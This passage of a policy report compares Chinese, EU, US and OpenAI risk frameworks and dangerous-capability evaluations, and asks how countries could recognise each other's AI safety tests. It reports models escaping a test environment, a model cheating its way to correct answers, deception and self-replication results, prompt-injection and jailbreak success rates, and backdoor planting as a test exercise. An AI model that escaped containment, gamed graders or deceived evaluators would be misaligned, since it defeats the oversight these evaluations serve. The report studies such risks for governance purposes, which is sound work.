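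Another reply, from Apollo Research, which studies the safety of advanced AI, is that the exemption ends once a company deploys a model, even internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the law. This argument is good for a model that already writes a company's code, but weaker for Anthropic's incidents, because those models were being tested at the time, not used for work.

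The Hugging Face case may be easier for regulators. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the attacking agents as built on a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption would not obviously cover its part in the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

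The EU's Code of Practice goes further than the narrow reading of the Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. They promise lighter tests at trigger points they set in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute, and a full assessment before the model goes on the market. But the Code is voluntary, so regulators probably could not use it to punish conduct that the Act exempts.

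The Commission may soon test this point. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and had sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the Office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

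On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

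China has a similar gap. The Framework precisely describes a model escaping from a test, but it is guidance, and GB/T 45654 covers only public services. Neither would require a Chinese developer to test an unreleased model for this behaviour beforehand.

### Help with a biological weapon

The frameworks' names for this risk differ more than their names for the other risks, but the difference matters least here. TC260's definitions place it under application risk, while the other three frameworks name weapons directly. Chinese and Western scientists already treat the danger as shared. In April 2026, a group including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed a statement calling on countries to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

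A dangerous-capability evaluation could serve all four frameworks. Testers might give novices a harmless laboratory task that requires some of the skills needed for a dangerous one, let half of them use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and compare the results. They would test separately whether the safeguards on the released product stop people from getting that help.

The category can still influence who runs which test. In 3.0, TC260 has separate guidelines for developing models, deploying applications, operating them and using them. An official who starts from "application risk" will look first to the company that offers the service. That company can test its filters and monitor its users. But if it licensed the model, it may be unable to remove the model's refusals for a proper capability test. The EU and OpenAI approaches have the developer test the model before release.

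Companies also define "before release" differently. Google reviews a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, before external launches and large internal deployments once a model reaches a critical threshold, according to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks*. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only at its Critical level. A model rated only High would therefore need safeguards at OpenAI before release but not during development, while Google might review a similar model earlier if many employees were going to use it.

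### An open-weight model without its safeguards

Suppose a developer publishes a model that refuses questions about pathogens, and a user retrains a copy to answer them, then tries to make a weapon. Under TC260's definitions, the fact that the safeguard can be removed is an inherent risk, and the user's attempt to make a weapon is an application risk.

The EU chapter treats removable guardrails only as a source of risk, so the provider has to ask which large-scale harms they could contribute to. They could matter for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, so one Chinese entry leads to at least three European ones. NIST would consider the setting in which someone uses the altered model, though the original developer may never learn about that use. OpenAI's framework has no category for open weights either, but a developer that applied it properly could hardly count a safeguard as protection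 if any user can delete it.

Because of this difference, an assessor who takes TC260's entry literally would measure only how much time, money and skill it takes to remove the safeguards. For the EU chapter, the assessor would also need to measure what the model can do afterwards. The two results might not match, since a model that loses its refusals in an hour might still provide no useful information about pathogens, while one whose safeguards take weeks to remove might then be extremely dangerous. A report on only one measure would mislead a regulator who needed the other.

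The developer has to run both tests before publication, because it can't recall the weights. If it published the weights in China without offering a public service, GB/T 45654 would not apply to it. A company that later built a chatbot on the model would have to test the chatbot's answers, but the user with a private copy would not have to.

### Politically prohibited content

If a chatbot argues for Taiwan's independence at a user's request, a Chinese assessor would probably record a violation of the rule against separatism. The Framework points to at least two possible causes, both inherent. The training data may have contained the argument, or the user may have bypassed the model's guardrails with an injection attack. The provider must test for such answers with the GB/T 45654 question banks before filing the service.

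The American and European frameworks have no equivalent to the Chinese content prohibitions. NIST's category for dangerous, violent or hateful content overlaps with a few of them, such as the ban on promoting terrorism, but not with the ban on separatist argument. The EU chapter's definition of harmful manipulation does not cover an answer just because the state dislikes it. OpenAI handles political uses of its products outside its Preparedness Framework.

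Assessors could even reach opposite conclusions about the same response. If a chatbot refused to argue for independence, a Chinese assessor would pass it, while a foreign assessor looking for political bias might fail it, especially if the chatbot agreed to argue the other side. More detailed translation can't fix this, because the assessors want different behaviour.

### Matching the categories

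| Case | Framework | Category | Who should act | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from a test | TC260 3.0 | Inherent; also application | Developer and test operator | Development and testing | Misconfigured exercise; isolation check |
| | NIST | Information security | Organisation running the test | Before and during the test | Review of scope, access and monitoring |
| | EU | Loss of control; cyber offence | Model provider | Whole life under the Code; legal reach before release disputed | Tests of behaviour and hacking ability |
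| | OpenAI | Cybersecurity; research categories | Developer | Before release; during development if Critical | Hacking and alignment tests |
| Biological weapon | TC260 3.0 | Application | Service provider, with data filtering by the developer | Training and operation | Data checks; misuse tests |
| | NIST | Weapons | Developer or deployer | Before use, then repeated | Misuse tests in the planned setting |
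| | EU | Weapons | Model provider | Trigger points in development; full assessment before release | Capability test; safeguard test |
| | OpenAI | Biological and chemical | Developer | Before release; during development if Critical | Capability test; safeguard test |
| Safeguards removed | TC260 3.0 | Inherent; later misuse is application | Developer | Before publication | Effort needed to remove safeguards |
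| | NIST | No single category | Whoever builds or deploys the model | When the setting is known | Test of the altered model in use |
| | EU | Source of several systemic risks | Model provider | Before publication | Capability test without safeguards |
| | OpenAI | No separate category | Developer | Before publication | Capability test without safeguards |
| Prohibited politics | TC260 3.0 | Inherent | Service provider | Before filing; after important updates | GB/T 45654 question banks |
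| | NIST | No counterpart | Nobody | None | None |
| | EU | No counterpart as systemic risk | Nobody under the chapter | None | None |
| | OpenAI | No counterpart | Nobody under this framework | None | None |

A crosswalk, a table that matches the items of one framework with those of another, could pair the entries on biological weapons almost one to one. It would only need notes on differences in scope, such as whether an entry also covers nuclear weapons or missiles. Test escapes need two Chinese entries and two European ones, while removable safeguards need one Chinese entry and several European ones. An accurate crosswalk would leave the foreign cells for prohibited politics empty, because a loose match with "harmful content" would suggest agreement that doesn't exist.

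For the first three cases, a category name is less informative than whether the testers had the bare model or the finished service, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the test came before or after release. A laboratory that tested only the public chatbot ran a different test from one that tested the model without refusals, even if both file their reports under "biological weapons".

Experts from China and elsewhere have already classified AI risks without using TC260's three categories. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, groups risks by their impact. CAICT, Alibaba Cloud and the British Standards Institution contributed to it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the EU's scientific panel. Its categories still overlap, because help with a weapon could fall under either criminal misuse or catastrophic risk. But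 for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, whichever of the two categories the harm falls under.

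## Dangerous-capability tests of Chinese and Western models

Evaluators in China, the United States and Britain already test many of the same dangerous abilities without using TC260's categories. Their tests are most alike for hacking, where they set similar tasks and sometimes run the same software. The scores are harder to compare than the tests themselves, because a score depends on how long the model may work, how many attempts it gets and which safeguards are on.

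### Seven risk areas in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, wrote a risk framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the framework to 18 models from seven developers: Alibaba and DeepSeek in China; Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the United States; and Mistral in France.

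The laboratory groups its seven risk areas under misuse, loss of control and systemic risk, not under inherent, application and derivative risk. For each risk, it considers the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible. For example, one risk could involve a poorly defended network, a criminal and a model's ability to write attack code.

It also sets two thresholds. A red line marks an outcome the laboratory considers intolerable, and a yellow line is an early warning. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine use with monitoring. Those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend development or deployment. These thresholds work much like those at OpenAI and Google, except that the laboratory mostly judges other organisations' models and can't make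 their developers stop.

| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking puzzles and autonomous attacks | All green |
| Biological and chemical | Correcting laboratory protocols, hazardous knowledge, refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing opinions through conversation | Mostly yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, deliberately poor test results | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
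| Uncontrolled AI research | Pursuing a hidden objective during development | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

The biological result is the least certain, and the laboratory said it would need more detailed threat analysis to say more. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the framework prescribes two question sets, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, for one biological red line. American researchers wrote both, so Chinese and American laboratories can at least compare their models' answers. But a model that answers correctly might still be unable to guide a novice through the laboratory work.

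### The 2026 edition

The laboratory updated its tests in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), lists 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-max and GLM-4.7 from the Beijing company Z.ai. The laboratory retested five areas, but not biological and chemical risks or collusion, so the biological results still date from July 2025.

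For hacking, they expanded a benchmark called PACEbench to 32 simulated environments of four types:

- **A:** one machine with one known flaw;
- **B:** several machines, usually including harmless ones that the model must learn to ignore;
- **C:** a chain in which the model must break into one machine to reach the next;
- **D:** a machine behind an up-to-date web firewall.

A model gets up to five attempts at each task and passes if any attempt succeeds. The overall score is 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D, where each letter is the model's score on that type of task.

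| Model | A | B | C | D | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| Grok 4 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

No model completed the longest chain, which combined three flaws across two connected networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got into the first machine but stalled when they had to move to the next.

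Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, yet their table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 credit for one firewall task in three. Without that credit, Claude's overall score would fall to about 0.27, and MiniMax's would fall from 0.153 to about 0.09. Some scores also don't fit the published formula, which counts seven type B tasks as passed or failed. The lowest possible score above zero is therefore 0.14, but three models have 0.05. The laboratory presumably gave partial credit. An outside team that followed the written method would get different figures even with identical test runs.

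The new persuasion tests are weaker evidence of danger. Models changed another model's stated opinion in 82% to 99% of conversations and manipulated its vote in 65% to 94% of cases. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate in the voting test and ByteDance's Doubao the highest. But the target was an AI model, and Liu and colleagues themselves conclude that such models are too compliant, so the results may reflect how easily models give in more than how well they persuade people.

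In the deception tests, corrupting only 1% to 5% of the training data made a model dishonest in unrelated areas. The laboratory classifies this experiment under deception, but TC260 would treat the corrupted data as an inherent risk.

Other Chinese institutions test for severe risks. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has its own frontier-risk benchmark, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026). Zhang and colleagues report that CAICT tested 15 Chinese code-writing models and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns, also standard among American evaluators, was how often non-professionals could get complete attack code from a model. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but hasn't published the results.

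### US government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now called CAISSI), part of NIST, evaluates Chinese models for the US government. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them, and DeepSeek's were far easier to hijack or jailbreak, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

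CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. A joint testing programme would have to leave out this test and the political questions in GB/T 45654.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) explains the method in detail. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. It used the American models through cloud services, but the capability tests used versions without system-level safeguards, the filters that operate around a model. All the models kept the refusals they had learned in training.

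Its two main hacking tests measure different skills. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, a browser component that OpenAI also used in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. A model earns up to 16 "flags" per flaw, with more flags for more powerful attacks, and its score is the share of all available flags it earns. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles, each marked as solved or unsolved.

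| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. It assumes the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. On CAISI's published scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a 50% chance becomes about 91%.

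CAISI then looks for an American model with similar ability. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in overall ability, which puts it about six months behind. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, which puts it about four months behind. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is only roughly true. For example, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 at building attacks but lost to it on the puzzles.

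The safeguard results depended on how CAISI asked. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks that only required it to build an attack. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded those answers for willingness and detail but not for accuracy, so the test doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon.

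### Objections to the American results

Chinese developers sometimes place their models closer to the frontier than CAISI does. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*), while DeepSeek's technical paper gave a lag of three to six months (CFR, *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*). The estimates are close enough that different benchmarks might explain the gap.

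The disagreement over GLM-5.2 is harder to settle. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written. Keeping the test private prevents developers from training on the answers, but it also means Z.ai can't check whether the test is fair.

Independent researchers have also objected that fixed token budgets penalise some models. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, uses unusually many tokens per problem, so it may run out of tokens on problems it could otherwise solve.

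A Chinese regulator might also doubt CAISI's neutrality, because its evaluations support the US government's AI Action Plan, which is meant to secure American leadership in AI as well as to assess foreign models. But CAISI took some care to be fair. It reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to check that it was running GLM-5.2 properly, and it reported that the model probably resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models.

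### How closely the methods match

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench and "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

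Shanghai's PACEbench and The Last Ones test similar skills, since both require a model to use one break-in to reach the next machine. The Shanghai laboratory used Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, for part of its 2025 work, and CAISI runs its agents in Inspect. The Shanghai laboratory and CAISI have also both used Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles. The tests differ much more in their details than in the skills they measure or the tools they use.

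| | PACEbench | ExploitBench at CAISI | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Web services on one or more machines | A browser component | About 20 machines |
| Limit | 80 or 150 steps | 300 messages | 100 million tokens |
| Score | Best of up to five attempts | Share of flags | Average step reached |
| Defences | Firewalls in three tasks | None around the component | No active defenders |

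The scoring rule alone can change the reported result. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, it would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing under Shanghai's best-of-five rule. One laboratory could therefore correctly report that Kimi K3 "solved" the network while another correctly reported a 90% failure rate.

PACEbench is smaller than The Last Ones but more realistic in that it includes firewalls and harmless machines. Agents that could exploit a flaw on a single machine often failed when they had to find the vulnerable one among several. UK AISI and CAISI therefore claim only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it initial access.

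### When several evaluators test one model

The international network of AI safety institutes has run joint exercises to find out how much such differences matter. Its founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. No Chinese body took part in the network's first three exercises.

In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, hallucination and multilingual ability. Members of the network then tested two open-weight models with translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, and compared AI graders' verdicts with people's. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the AI graders still needed human checks. In 2025 the network tested agents on data leaks, fraud and hacking, focusing on how to run such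 tests rather than ranking the models. According to NIST, the network has since published a list of key practices and open questions. NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous tasks. Qiao and colleagues also call for coordinated evaluations in their report for the World Internet Conference, with results that others can compare and review.

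Tests of Chinese models show the same problems:

- **Language:** CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An English-only test would have missed most of the censorship.
- **Prompting:** GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics without a special prompt from Z.ai. In Shanghai, attacks hidden in outside code succeeded against every agent in at least 82% of cases. A safety reminder cut this to about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro but left it at 89% for ByteDance's Seed-OSS.
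- **Grading:** Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers by cheating in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A grader that checks only the final answer would count this as skill.
- **Agent set-up:** CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench on 8 July. Its joint assessment with UK AISI, two weeks later, put the same model at 24% on the same benchmark. The difference is nearly three times the standard error of the earlier score, so a change in the set-up is a likelier explanation than chance.

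Evaluators nevertheless tend to agree on how models compare. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* judged GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, and CAISI found the same with different tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2 but unable to complete any of Irregular's hardest challenges. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 also beat GLM-5.2 but never gained full control of the target, the most severe kind of attack on ExploitBench. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws tested.

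GLM-5.3 attracted even more evaluators. Z.ai announced it in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then drew these findings:

| Evaluator | Main finding on GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| CAISI | Most capable open-weight model at hacking |
| Anthropic | Can build complete attacks by itself; simple tricks beat its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time |
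| Irregular | Completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an openly available model |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | More than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code |

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of CAISI and Anthropic. Irregular's result comes from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), and the Japanese result comes from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). All four results point in the same direction, but "3 of 13" and "more than twice" can't be combined into one measurement.

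Anthropic, a direct competitor of Z.ai, says GLM-5.3 was released without meaningful safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai says it added several layers, including filters for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to refuse malicious tasks. Part of the disagreement may come from testing different things, because the filters on Z.ai's own service don't come with the downloaded weights.

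### Moonshot trims Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to build a lasting safeguard into the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from the model's training before releasing them, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

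Like TC260's filter for weapons data, this change is an inherent-risk measure meant to reduce an application risk. An American or European evaluator would call it a safeguard against cyber offence, but would run the same hacking test before and after it.

The effect was modest. The model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but it still scored about two and a half times as high as Kimi K3. The average doesn't show which abilities Moonshot removed, and losing the most dangerous tenth of the tasks would matter far more than losing a random tenth. Filtering also has drawbacks, since people who defend networks need many of the same skills, and Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability in New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot was promoting the model as its most capable open-weight model of its size.

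*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls Moonshot's account of the reduction unusually frank for a product launch, but points out that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights came out. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so outsiders can now test the 81%. They can't test the 90.5%, or confirm how much the filtering achieved, unless Moonshot also shares the version it measured before the reduction. They could still retrain the public model on attack material and measure how quickly the lost ability returns, which may be the more useful test for an open-weight model.

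### Unequal access

Western evaluators can often test Chinese models more thoroughly than Chinese evaluators can test American ones. Z.ai and Moonshot publish their weights, so CAISI can run their models on its own machines for as long as it likes. CAISI also gets American models without their outer filters. The Shanghai laboratory presumably had to use the public versions of GPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini and Grok, with the filters on. Grok 4's score of 0.012 on PACEbench could mean that the model is bad at hacking, that something blocked its attempts, or that it worked poorly with the laboratory's agent software.

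The advantage disappears when a Chinese company keeps its model closed, as Alibaba does with Qwen3-max. While Kimi K3's weights were still private, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

The agreement among evaluators also comes almost entirely from hacking tests, where a computer can check whether an attack worked. Evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. CAISI's published biology test of GLM-5.2 measures willingness to answer rather than capability, and Shanghai's latest biology results are more than a year old. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores Chinese and Western developers together under the EU's categories, but its test of direct requests for chemical or biological harm also measures refusals. Country of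 origin was a poor guide to how often a model refused. Among Chinese developers, Z.ai scored 95.3 and DeepSeek 50.5, while among Western developers, Anthropic scored 94.4 and Mistral 18.8.

Test results showing that a model has a dangerous capability are easier to share than negative results. If a laboratory in Shanghai or Washington shows that a model can take over a test network, the other side can replay the attack and accept the finding without trusting the laboratory. If the laboratory reports that the model failed, the other side needs to know how many attempts it made, what tools and budget it had, and whether anything blocked it. Even then, the result shows only that this laboratory didn't find the capability.

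## What mutual recognition of evaluations would require

A safety certificate usually means that a laboratory looked for a problem and didn't find one. A foreign authority can't confirm this result by replaying an attack, so it has to decide whether to trust the laboratory and its method. Regulators in other fields handle this through mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts test results or certificates issued under another's system.

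### How recognition works in other fields

Suppose a Chinese company wants to sell an electric kettle in Germany. An international standard specifies how to measure the current that leaks through the kettle's body and the maximum allowed. An accreditation body has checked that the laboratory has suitable equipment and staff. The laboratory follows a decision rule for what to report when a reading is so close to the limit that measurement error could change the verdict. Under an agreement, the German certifier must accept the result instead of repeating the test.

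For electrical goods, that agreement is IECEE, a certification system of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IECEE's *CNCA* lists China's certification authority as a voting member, with an acceptance date of 1990. Members can declare national differences, such as plug shapes, which laboratories test in addition to the common requirements.

Mutual recognition doesn't require identical standards. France and Germany recognise each other's "fixed-time" cybersecurity certificates, for which testers get a set amount of time to attack a product. According to the agreement published by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, each side keeps its national criteria but works towards comparable levels of assurance and towards trust in the other's technical judgement. This is easier for agencies that already cooperate closely.

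### Certificates, test data and reports

An authority that accepts a foreign certificate accepts the foreign body's conclusion, so a kettle certified as safe abroad can go on sale. An authority can instead accept only the test data and draw its own conclusion. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) do this for chemicals. They accept safety studies that foreign laboratories carried out under agreed methods, but each country decides whether to allow the chemical. An authority that only reads a foreign report makes no commitment and may repeat every test.

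AI evaluators in China and the West are almost entirely at the reading stage. Qiao and colleagues recommend starting with exchanges on methods and joint evaluations, then gradually exploring mutual recognition of results. Of the 24 countries they assessed, including China and the United States, more than half had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international standards work and sharing evaluation protocols, but fewer than 30% had them for mutual recognition of certificates. The indicator for certificate recognition also covers dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement, so it measures recognition only roughly.

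AI evaluations often produce no certificate that another country could recognise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes tests, which produce evidence about a model, from certification, which checks a claim about it, and accreditation, which checks the assessor. In the 20 jurisdictions it covers, developers and deployers mostly check themselves, and independent assessors, if there are any, tend to be involved only at certification. The companies with the most capable models are in a similar position. Google's framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In China, providers do most of the GB/T 45654 testing. If China and the United States recognised each other's results today, each would largely be trusting the other country's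 companies.

### The same risk

The boundary between inherent and application risk is an obstacle to this first condition only if a certificate uses the category name. "Passed for inherent risk" could mean several different sets of tests. A certificate that reports a specific result, such as "ignored malicious instructions hidden in web pages in 97 of 100 attempts", means much the same in any country.

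Documents with Chinese lead authors don't even use the word "inherent" consistently. Qiao and colleagues ask evaluators to distinguish "inherent harmful capabilities from residual risks after safeguards are applied", which is how risk managers use the word but not how TC260 does. They would count a model's ability to help make a pathogen as inherent, whereas TC260 classes such help as an application risk.

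Shared vocabulary also hides differences in what counts as too much risk. The study of 20 jurisdictions found that they increasingly name the same mechanisms, such as red-teaming, but differ on thresholds. For loss of control, there is often no test to compare. Controllability testing, which checks whether people can stop or override a system, appeared only four times in the documents: three times in one framework from New South Wales and once in India's guidelines.

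### The same object

Two laboratories must also test the same thing, whether that is the bare weights, the model with its safeguards, or the deployed service. TC260's inherent risk category includes plug-ins and the web pages an agent reads, so a laboratory that had only the weights couldn't test for all of it. Whether a certificate covers inherent or application risks, it therefore has to state what was tested.

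Confirming that a model hasn't changed since it was evaluated is fairly easy if its weights are open. The laboratory can publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights file, which changes if anyone alters the weights. A hosted service is harder to check because its provider can replace a filter without telling anyone.

Certificates for ordinary IT products can stay valid for years, but an AI certificate might be out of date within weeks. Qiao and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the result after each major version update and retesting after any fix. GB/T 45654 has a similar rule but leaves the provider to reassess its own service. A foreign authority would want to know about the update and see the new result.

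### A comparable method and a competent tester

Joint tests have shown how much prompts, budgets and the number of attempts can change a score. To avoid disputes like the one over CAISI's private software test, both laboratories could draw from a shared, private question bank. The distinction between inherent and application risks has little bearing on either problem.

It also doesn't explain the shortage of qualified testers. China's national accreditation body already belongs to the international arrangement under which accreditors accept one another's approval of testing laboratories. But an accreditor checks competence in a defined method, and most dangerous-capability evaluations don't yet have a settled one. Dubai's financial centre has gone furthest among the 20 jurisdictions in setting up third-party certification, using its data protection commissioner's existing power to accredit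 certifiers. This helps establish the institutions for certification, but certifiers still need a sound test.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that the main private organisations evaluating frontier AI safety were all in the United States and Britain. They also specialise, with Apollo Research focusing on deception, for instance, and SecureBio on biological risks. The study suggests that this geographic concentration may reflect a lack of third-party evaluation elsewhere more than a lack of political support, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework mentions third-party auditing.

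China has government-linked institutions that do work similar to that of the US and British institutes. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a review by the Washington think tank IAPS, recommends different Chinese partners for different topics, so a foreign institute might need one partner for technical evaluations and another for standards.

AI testing laboratories could check one another by testing identical samples, as laboratories in other fields do. An organiser could plant a known backdoor in an open-weight model and send copies to laboratories in Shanghai, London and Washington without revealing the trigger. A laboratory that missed the backdoor wouldn't be ready to certify models as free of them. The exercise would reveal no company secrets, and the participants could agree on the result even if they classified backdoors differently.

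### The same pass rule

To pass GB/T 45654, for example, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 questions. Suppose a model's true rate is 91%, meaning it would give acceptable answers to 91% of all the questions an assessor might reasonably ask.

In a sample of 1,000, the expected number of acceptable answers is 910, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.91 × 0.09), or about 9. The model fails if it gives 899 or fewer, which is a little more than one standard deviation below the expected number. Under the binomial distribution, the model would fail about 12% of the time even though it is good enough.

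The model must pass two such samples, one graded by people and the other by software. If the samples are independent and the graders equally strict, the chance that it fails at least one is about 23%.

Suppose a foreign authority wants more certainty and accepts a model only if the sample gives 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%. The model then needs about 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000. The table compares the two rules, using one sample per laboratory.

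| True rate | Passes with 900 | Two laboratories disagree, using 900 | Passes with 916 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 17% | 28% | Under 1% |
| 90% | 53% | 50% | 5% |
| 91% | 88% | 22% | 27% |
| 92% | 99% | 2% | 70% |
| 93% | Over 99% | Under 1% | 96% |

The 91% model usually passes with a threshold of 900 and usually fails with a threshold of 916, even though the questions, answers and grading are the same. Neither rule is wrong, but an authority that chooses 900 gives borderline models the benefit of the doubt, and one that chooses 916 doesn't. The two authorities would have to agree on this before they could accept each other's certificates. They could exchange test data without agreeing, because each could apply its own rule to the raw score.

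Larger samples reduce the role of chance. With about 4,400 questions, the 91% model would fail the 90% mark only 1% of the time. A joint question bank would also help. If it held exactly 2,000 questions and the model answered 91% of them acceptably, a random draw of 1,000 would cover half the bank and reduce the chance of failure to about 5%.

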